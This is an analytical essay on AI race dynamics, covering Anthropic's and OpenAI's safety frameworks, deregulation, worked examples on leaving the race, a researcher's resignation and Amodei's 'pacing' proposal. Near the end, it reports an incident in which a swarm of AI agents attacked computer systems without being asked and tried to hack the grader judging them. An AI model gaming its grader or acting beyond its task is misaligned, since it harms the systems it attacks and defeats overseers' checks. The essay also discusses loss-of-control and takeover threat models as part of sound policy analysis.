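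Some people who had relied on the old promise felt misled. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that no Anthropic employee had described the policy to them as depending on other companies adopting one. Apart from the emergency exception, the 2023 wording supports this commenter, but the 2025 footnote doesn't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that to the company breaking them silently later.

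### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2023) introduced it, the company wrote that it was becoming "even more careful" as its systems got closer to AGI. In April 2025 it published a new version. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists as one of the improvements that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the line soon drew criticism.

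The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than the summary suggests. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed such a system. It could then lower its safeguards only in the area concerned, such as biological weapons, and only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they were. Anthropic's 2025 footnote did not require the company to stay more protective than the careless rival.

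A less noticed passage may matter more. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is part of the ordinary decision and doesn't trigger the public announcement that the clause requires. A rival's carelessness could therefore lower OpenAI's standard without anybody invoking the clause.

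### When everyone adds only a little

Both companies are reasoning about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds when others are already available. This reasoning makes sense for some dangers but not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model gives terrorists a 2 per cent chance of making a deadly pathogen. They need only one such model, so a second with similar abilities might raise the chance to just 2.1 per cent.

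Now suppose that 2 per cent is the chance that a model escapes its developer's control. A second company's model is another system that might escape. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396

or almost 4 per cent. The rival's recklessness has done nothing to make the second model safer, so it is a poor reason to take less care with it.

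Even for misuse, every company except the first careless one can use the argument. If ten companies release equally dangerous models, each can say that it added almost nothing to the danger from the other nine, like Glover's bandits, who each take one bean from every plate. OpenAI's condition limits this by requiring it to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, but one very careless rival would lower that minimum a lot.

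Anthropic added a different check in 2026. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, have to approve the risk report supporting that decision. The company also has to explain how its precautions compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Deregulation and the Pentagon

American officials have been more open than the companies about putting speed first. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In its Action Plan of July 2025, his administration counted the revocation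 as progress, told agencies to look for other rules that hindered AI, and suggested that states with burdensome AI laws should get less federal money. It also kept some precautions, such as working with developers to test leading models for risks to national security.

Competition with China was the main public justification for the plan, but probably not the only cause of the deregulation. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party had already promised to repeal Biden's order because it said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The party dislikes regulation in most industries, so it might well have removed these rules even if China had no AI companies.

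In the defence department's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In 2020 the same department had adopted ethical principles for AI, including one that it must be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Hegseth's instruction weakens that principle even if it remains in force, because an official choosing between meeting a deadline and testing for another month now knows that the secretary considers delay the worse mistake.

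Commercial pressure can't explain the memorandum, since the Pentagon doesn't sell AI, but ordinary military rivalry could. Armed forces wanted to get new weapons ahead of their enemies long before anybody talked about superintelligence. A general who thinks AI is just another useful weapon, and that no country will ever dominate the rest with it, could agree with every word. The sentence also only states priorities, so it is not evidence that anybody has skipped a test.

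### Racing in a game

Researchers can't rerun the AI race with different leaders, but they can simulate it with role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Intelligence Rising. Players act as governments and technology companies. Over several turns, they choose what to develop and whom to work with, and facilitators decide the results.

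The paper draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. They found that races repeatedly destabilised the imagined world. Players often made international agreements but struggled to make them robust.

The game is useful for seeing how a race can develop, but it is weak evidence of how often real leaders would race. The facilitators' impressions can't provide a reliable rate. Researchers who worry about AI races also helped design the game, and its rules partly determine how tempting racing is. Players know they will go home in a few hours, so they may take risks that a president wouldn't, or be more idealistic than a president could be. A better way to test the belief's effect would be to tell half the groups that one winner was certain, keep the rules the same, and compare how much each half spent on safety.

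### Precautions that grew

Companies in the race have also added precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many of the researchers who work on AI safety, and give them access to the most capable models. Explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier version forced it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on a stricter set of protections in May 2025. It had expected, in its own rules, that the security part alone would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its staff, which is a large share for a company to commit if it only wants to go faster.

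Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework, to which it added a new level of capability to watch for in April 2026. Competition can also strengthen precautions, at least while they are affordable. Under its new rules, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's much better safeguard if it could put it in place for about what it cost the rival or less, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

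The companies have also become more open about danger. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important details. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Some developers have let evaluators work inside the company.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" abilities in cyberattack and defence, the highest category in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A company that cared only about speed could have kept this to itself. But when OpenAI published the framework in 2025, it had not specified how it would respond to critical capabilities, according to the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote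 its Preparedness Framework*. It released a later Astra model in November 2026. The framework allows the release of such a model with good enough safeguards, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards. It does show that a company can admit a danger and still release a related model within months.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes rules that would bind his own company. The largest models would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. This fits the company's argument about collective action, because a rule that applied to every company would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage against its American competitors. Compulsory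 testing might also suit large companies, which can afford it more easily than small ones can.

The most surprising counterexample is the US government's intervention in model releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis that October described the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

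An administration that talks constantly about winning was therefore willing to slow its own country's leading companies, at least for a few weeks. This is evidence that belief in a race doesn't always override precautions. But the government's motive is hard to determine because it used export controls, which exist to keep technology away from foreigners. An official who wanted America to win would have a reason to use them even without fearing a loss of control of AI.

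### How much of this is due to the race?

Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for its rewrite. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

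But belief in a race can't explain the timing of the rewrite. When Anthropic's founders started the company, they already thought that somebody would build advanced AI with or without them, and they still promised in 2023 to pause. By 2026, that promise was likely to be harder to keep. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company already had the security that this threshold required, but the next threshold would have required protection against theft by foreign governments. In its explanation, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of such security "currently not possible".

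Anthropic might therefore have had to stop under its own rules. Even if it had no opinion about who should win, it would have had a strong motive to rewrite them, because it could have lost customers and investors during a long pause. The company also gave two reasons that have little to do with rivals: its tests were too ambiguous to convince anyone else of the danger, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

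Companies have also loosened their rules without mentioning rivals. Anthropic's policy changelog lists several examples. In October 2024 the company doubled the permitted gap between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule made teams rush. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. That May, the month it activated its stricter protections, it narrowed the range of dishonest employees those protections had to stop. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not think the risk fitted its definition of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports from around the same time that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. All these changes saved time or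 effort, whatever the companies believed about the future.

The belief probably had more influence on the form of Anthropic's new promises. A company that cared only about profit would have little reason to promise a delay while it was in the lead, because that is when a delay would sacrifice the most advantage over its competitors. The promise makes more sense coming from people who value a lead for what they could do with it. But Anthropic hasn't yet had to give up anything to keep the promise. Keeping it would be better evidence of what the company believes if Anthropic had a clear lead, a model it couldn't show to be safe, and customers waiting for that model.

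## Is racing to win worse for safety than disengaging?

Competition gives developers reasons to cut precautions, and some have loosened theirs. But one developer leaving the race doesn't necessarily make the world safer, because the others keep going.

The effect of leaving depends on who leaves. If a leading developer shuts down, the race may slow and someone else will probably win it. If a safety researcher resigns, the pace and the likely winner don't change much, but the company may become less careful. A voter who loses interest doesn't remove any company from the race, whereas a state can withdraw all of its companies at once.

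### A leading developer leaves

In this invented example, two developers are racing with even odds. There is a 30 per cent risk that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, which scores 0. A safe win scores 100 if it is ours and 40 if it is the rival's, so the average safe win is worth 70. Racing is worth

0.7 × 70 = 49

Now suppose that we shut down. With nobody left to beat, the rival slows down and takes more care, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. But only the rival can now win, so leaving is worth

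0.8 × 40 = 32

| | We race | We leave |
|---|---|---|
| We win safely | 35% | 0% |
| The rival wins safely | 35% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 30% | 20% |
| Expected score | 49 | 32 |

Leaving the race makes a catastrophe a third less likely but still scores worse than racing, because we give up our own 35 per cent chance of a safe win. Since the rival's win is valued at 40, leaving could score at most 40, even if it removed the danger completely.

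If the rival's safe win is worth v instead of 40, racing is worth 35 + 0.35v and leaving is worth 0.8v, so leaving is better when v is above about 78. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore still disagree about leaving if one of them places a lower value on the rival's safe win.

It also matters which rival would win. An Anthropic employee might score a Chinese victory at 40 but an OpenAI victory at 90, because OpenAI is subject to the same laws and courts as Anthropic. If OpenAI were the only rival, racing would score 66.5 and leaving would score 72. If an American developer left the race, the most likely beneficiary would be another American company, although American developers often justify competing by pointing to China.

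The comparison also depends on the score for catastrophe. In the example, our win scores 60 points more than the rival's, and the rival's win scores only 40 points more than catastrophe. Many people would think that second gap far too small if the catastrophe were human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance. Racing and leaving would be equally good if catastrophe scored minus 170, and leaving would be better if it scored any lower.

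The assumption that the rival would slow down may be wrong. When a company closes, its rival is an obvious candidate to hire its researchers and rent its data centres. If the rival kept up its speed and the risk stayed at 30 per cent, leaving would be worth only 28. If several rivals were left, they would still have a reason to race one another.

A developer that is far behind gives up less by leaving. If its chance of winning were one in ten, racing would be worth 32.2, almost the same as leaving. But the leader may hardly notice when a weak competitor drops out, so the risk would probably fall by less.

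In a 2023 TIME essay, Katja Grace argues that whether to hurry should depend on several facts, including how much a slower pace improves safety, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. She argues that somebody can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a losing move. If people's separate incentives do trap them in a race, she thinks the best move is to leave it where possible. She suggests doing this by talking to rivals, making commitments that others can check, and lobbying governments. A company that shuts down on its own does none of these, so her essay is a better argument for negotiating than for quitting alone.

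### The case for a careful leader

In the example, both developers had the same risk, but people who stay in the race usually believe that they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose instead that our system would cause a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time and the rival's 40 per cent. While both race, the overall risk is still 30 per cent. If we leave and the rival's risk falls by 10 points, the overall risk stays the same, so even someone who didn't mind who won would gain nothing by leaving.

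A careful company in the lead may also be able to do things that a company outside the race can't. It can give up some of its lead to do safety work when its systems become dangerous, and it can set an example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies soon after Anthropic did, and they would have had less reason to follow a company that had stopped building models.

The best reply to this is that a lead buys only some kinds of safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

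- a system with the wrong goals takes over
- people use an obedient system to seize power
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses
- people hand over power to AI bit by bit, because anyone who doesn't falls behind.

A leader that spends six months making its system obedient addresses only the danger of a system with the wrong goals. The other dangers require laws, treaties and institutions, and a legislature can't pass good laws twice as fast just because AI is improving twice as fast. By racing to get ahead, the leader has also reduced the time everyone has to prepare.

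A defender of the careful leader can answer that leaving gives legislatures more time only if the rivals slow down, and that the leader can lobby for the laws with more authority than a company that has given up. This is a fair answer if the leader really is more careful, but every developer can believe it is the most careful, and at most one can be right. If our company had misjudged itself and its risk was 40 per cent, like the rival's, leaving would make a catastrophe less likely. The argument for staying therefore depends on a comparison that the company has strong incentives to misjudge.

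### A safety researcher leaves

When a safety researcher resigns from a leading developer, the company keeps making its models more capable at about the same speed, and its chance of winning hardly changes. The resignation mainly affects precautions, because the company loses some safety expertise, at least until it finds a replacement, and may also lose someone who was willing to object. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will raise fewer objections.

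Staying also gives a researcher access to the most capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the best arguments for racing, although they reject its conclusion. Results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and strong systems may be able to do some of the safety research themselves. On this view, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

One reply uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest level it has reached. It is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Some researchers work on extending the range, but many others work on finding out where the frontier and the range are, for example by testing whether a model can deceive people. If the tests show that the next model will be too dangerous,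 the finding is useful only if somebody stops. In a company that can't stop, much of the work on measuring danger loses its value.

Speed also reduces what researchers can learn from each model. If development goes twice as fast, people have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it.

Whether a safety researcher should stay at an AI company depends on the job and the company. Someone who finds better ways of controlling powerful systems may help everybody, including rivals who copy the method. An evaluator whose warnings the company ignores does much less good and may make the company look more careful than it is. That evaluator could still be useful if the results reach a regulator, which is easier to arrange from inside the company.

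### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry.

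Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were locked in a race, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly and they therefore had to build the technology themselves. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. In the worked example, that would mean they were scoring a rival's win too low.

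Some of his former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and Stanciuc presents the two men as reaching different conclusions from the same argument, that stopping leaves the most advanced AI development to whoever worries least about the risks.

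But the two men also had different jobs, so Coxon could have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they held the same beliefs about the danger and the rivals. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his leaving slowed the race if it had any effect on it. Hubinger's work is meant to make models safer, so his leaving would probably have meant fewer precautions.

Coxon's departure probably made little difference to Anthropic's speed, since he had been there for only four months and the company could replace him. But it drew unusual attention. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post within five days. By the same count, Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, over similar worries, got 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that more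 senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

paddo attributes the attention to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had written. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, is less sure, and suggests that recent events may have prepared the public. An AI had just solved a famous problem in mathematics, and a swarm of AI agents had hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test. Either way, somebody who is thinking of resigning in protest can't count on a similar response. Most such resignations have reached far fewer people.

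In the following days, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the risks of AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his proposal to slow the industry down, which several rival executives endorsed. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Sanders was already drafting his bill. Amodei gave other reasons for his essay (the hacking incident and the prospect of self-improving AI), and he may have been writing it for some time. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei wanted progress to continue more slowly. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a harsh judgement after one day,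 but Amodei did accept Coxon's account of the danger while keeping Anthropic in the race.

Coxon stopped building AI but did not disengage. He gave interviews and asked for a ban, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought prevention was impossible. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he said that people at the companies were "begging to be regulated" and would love an international body to let them go at a reasonable pace. For a few weeks, he probably had more influence on the outcome than he'd had as one of many researchers.

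Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon feared AGI long before he joined either company and timed his exit with help from allies in effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk. The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, though paddo points out that this is how an ordinary press embargo works. If Goertzel is right, the resignation was even less like disengagement. It also had a hidden downside, because Coxon would have spent three years making AI more capable before he warned people about it.

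His warning carried weight because he had done that work, and because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. A researcher who had quietly declined a job at OpenAI three years earlier would have done less to speed up AI, but 169 million people would not have read about it. Joining a company in order to resign from it still isn't sensible, because the researcher would certainly do the three years of work but might not get the attention.

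### A state leaves

A state can leave the race by forbidding its companies to build more capable systems. This slows the race more than one company's exit would, because no domestic competitor can take over the work. But the concern about foreign control is also hardest to answer in this case, because if the United States stopped and China did not, China would probably build the most powerful systems eventually.

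But China might take a long time to catch up. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) argues that Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models. Hyams thinks China would probably slow down if America did. He is a former technology executive and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules. His argument is strongest for the period after China has caught up, when its companies would have nothing better to copy. Until then they could keep closing the gap, though Hyams does not think they are close to catching up.

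China's leaders may also have their own reasons to slow down. Hyams cites a September 2026 warning by Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. Chen called for more control over AI, but that could mean slower development or just tighter censorship.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice between racing and holding back in three versions of one table. They begin with the scores that an advocate of racing might give. Then they lower the score for a race between both countries, because of the dangers it would bring, and finally the score for racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. These are one country's scores at each stage:

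| Our choice | Rival's choice | An advocate's view | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They say that by the last column racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, because racing no longer scores higher than holding back for every choice the rival could make. But it never scores lower, so a government that looked only at these scores would lose nothing by racing.

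Their argument also requires that a country's choice affect its rival's. If we race, the rival has more to fear and is more likely to race too. Let a be the chance that the rival races if we hold back, and b the chance that it races if we race. With the scores in the last column, holding back is worth 3 − 3a and racing is worth 3 − 2b, so holding back is better when a is less than two thirds of b. If our racing would make the rival certain to race, holding back is better when there is more than a one in three chance that the rival would hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores matters, so the two-thirds threshold is just an illustration. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would make holding back more attractive.

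Someone who believes that an AI winner is inevitable thinks the rival will race whatever we do. Both a and b are then 1, and racing scores 1 against 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race in that case, which they consider unrealistic because no actor is certain to race no matter what. They may therefore disagree with the believer mainly about whether the rival can be influenced, and much less about what to do if it can't.

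Their footnote about extinction could change even that conclusion. If a race between both countries were dangerous enough, its score would fall below 0, and a country would do better to stay out even if its rival was sure to race. But the score for staying out would fall too, since a rival racing alone can also lose control of its AI. To justify staying out, the country would therefore have to believe, as in the example of the two developers, that its absence made the rival's project a good deal safer.

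Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose a race with China, that the race could lead to war, and that both countries could lose control of AI.

The risk of losing is a reason not to start a race. Once the race is under way, that risk is a poor reason to leave, because a country that drops out while its rival continues is certain not to win.

Racing could raise the risk of war, but leaving the race on one's own could too. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war. They doubt that either country would attack the other's data centres while superintelligence remained only a theory, since both have nuclear weapons. But they point out that states have started wars because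 they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also think that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A country that left the race on its own could end up in that position, and might become more frightened even though it would threaten its rival less.

Loss of control is the clearest reason to leave the race, because racing leaves less time and money for safety, and everyone suffers if control is lost. Still, a government could fear a rival's win more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the example of the two developers, officials who really believed the slogan would rate a rival's win as worse than catastrophe and would never leave the race, however great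 the danger.

Rendall and colleagues want America to avoid provoking a race and to work on safety, alone if necessary, and share the results, rather than simply drop out. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a Soviet officer to launch a missile without orders. Similarly, no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A government could share safety research whether or not it was racing, though some methods of making AI follow instructions would also make the rival's AI more useful to the rival's army.

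A supporter of racing could reply that a country with the best systems will have the most useful safety research to share and will negotiate from a stronger position. Aschenbrenner's plan relied on this. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumed Washington would care about a safety regime once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

### Voters stop paying attention

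Most voters can't build AI, so for them racing means supporting politicians who promise to win, and disengaging means ignoring the subject. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, writes that posts like Coxon's leave the public feeling "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", and that Coxon failed to say what people were supposed to do. People who are frightened and see nothing they can do may well stop paying attention.

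When voters disengage, the speed of AI development doesn't change at first. The effect comes later, through the laws that legislators do or don't pass. In the Fox News poll, voters who wanted a careful approach outnumbered those who wanted rapid progress by about four to one. If three quarters of the cautious voters stopped letting the issue affect their vote, the remaining voters would be evenly split. Politicians would then have no electoral reward for favoring caution, even though public opinion hadn't changed.

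Decisions about AI would then fall even more to the companies and officials already making them. If Coxon is right that researchers want somebody to regulate them, they need voters who will keep asking for it, because Sanders can't pass a bill without much public support.

A developer that leaves the race may slow it, and a worried safety researcher who resigns may draw attention to a danger, but a voter who gives up does neither. Voting for a candidate who promises to win the race is probably worse for safety than not voting, but voters can instead support a candidate who promises rules for AI, which takes no more effort.

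## Can developers who think AI is coming anyway agree to slow down?

A developer that quits the race on its own gives up its chance of winning, and its rivals may carry on as fast as before. If all the leading developers slowed down together, each could keep its place and have more time to work on safety. Dario Amodei proposed this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training better models but take long enough to make each one safe, while outsiders check that they do.

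Amodei still expects somebody to build very powerful AI, but he has changed his mind about how fast it should come. In Borretti's terms, someone can think superintelligence is 20-inevitable and still deny that it is 2-inevitable. Pacing AI development makes sense only to people who think the arrival date can still change.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation. His second is a fear that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

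His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the "grader" judging their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

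He also says he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei came to think that the danger was greater and that researchers could make better use of extra time. Nothing in this explanation suggests that rivals had become easier to stop. He seems to have reached a conclusion similar to the one in the earlier worked example, where making any winner safer could be worth more than improving one's own odds, even to somebody who thought prevention was impossible.

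### Slowing down without falling behind

The plan has three steps. In the first, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

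In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can.

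Much of this still follows the logic of a race. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to negotiate with China about safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips.

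The chip controls in the plan are meant to hold China back while American companies slow down. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a newsletter article (Parekh, 2026), reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If they slowed down by a year or two and Chinese companies kept going at full speed, they would lose the whole lead. They can take the extra time and stay ahead only if China also slows down or is held back. But Beijing took the chip controls to be the real purpose of Amodei's September essay, so the controls also make the third step of the plan harder.

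### A speed limit on self-improvement

Part 2 outlines an American law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. A government agency, or testers it had licensed, would examine the models and could block their training or release. The law would also require embedded evaluators and bar companies from proceeding with models above certain capability levels unless safety improved to match.

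In the newest proposal, Dario Amodei would forbid companies to use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He wants this waiting period to draw a line on what he describes as a spectrum of self-improvement. At one end, companies already use models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks AI can't do yet but may be able to do soon. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

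Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days.

Even that is generous, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model lets them make m times as much progress per day as the old one. In a wait of w days with the old model, they get as far as they would have got in w/m days with the new one, so the wait delays them by

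w × (1 − 1/m)

Over six generations, the delay in days is:

| Waiting period | New model speeds up research by half | Doubles it | Multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 | 42 | 76 |
| 60 days | 120 | 180 | 324 |
| 90 days | 180 | 270 | 486 |

A waiting period has the most effect when each model is far better at research than the last, which is the situation Amodei fears. In that case, a wait of 60 to 90 days could provide about the extra year he hopes for. A 14-day wait would provide far less, and Amodei calls Anthropic's version a "first small step". A company could also try to avoid the longer wait by improving its models in small stages, none of them "significantly" better than the one before.

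### What the companies have done

Anthropic gave up more with its other measures. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November until January at the earliest. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by then. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

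Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Six weeks is a meaningful delay when, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only on 19 November, rose about 7 per cent on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would do little harm, or that a safer model would sell better. We can't tell which from one morning's trading, but the rise is evidence that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down.

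The company also had reasons to want good publicity. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Altman endorsed the September essay, and Amodei credits OpenAI with a new way to measure how capable a model is. But OpenAI released a later version of Astra in November, two months after Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. The release doesn't break any agreement, because the companies haven't made one.

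### Supporters and critics

Parekh reports that Altman and Musk backed Amodei within hours, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, dissented. The endorsements committed the companies to little, because a company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. They still have some value in a trust dilemma, where each side mainly needs reassurance about the others. But somebody has to turn the separate offers into one agreement and check that the companies keep it.

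Some critics think the plan serves Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. In June, Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), called this "pretty convenient" for a company whose billions in revenue would continue during a pause.

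A pause that froze every company in place would benefit the leader. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limits, but a weaker reason to reject limits altogether. The concern about favoring the leader also doesn't fit the six-week delay very well, because Anthropic imposed that delay on itself while its rivals remained free to catch up.

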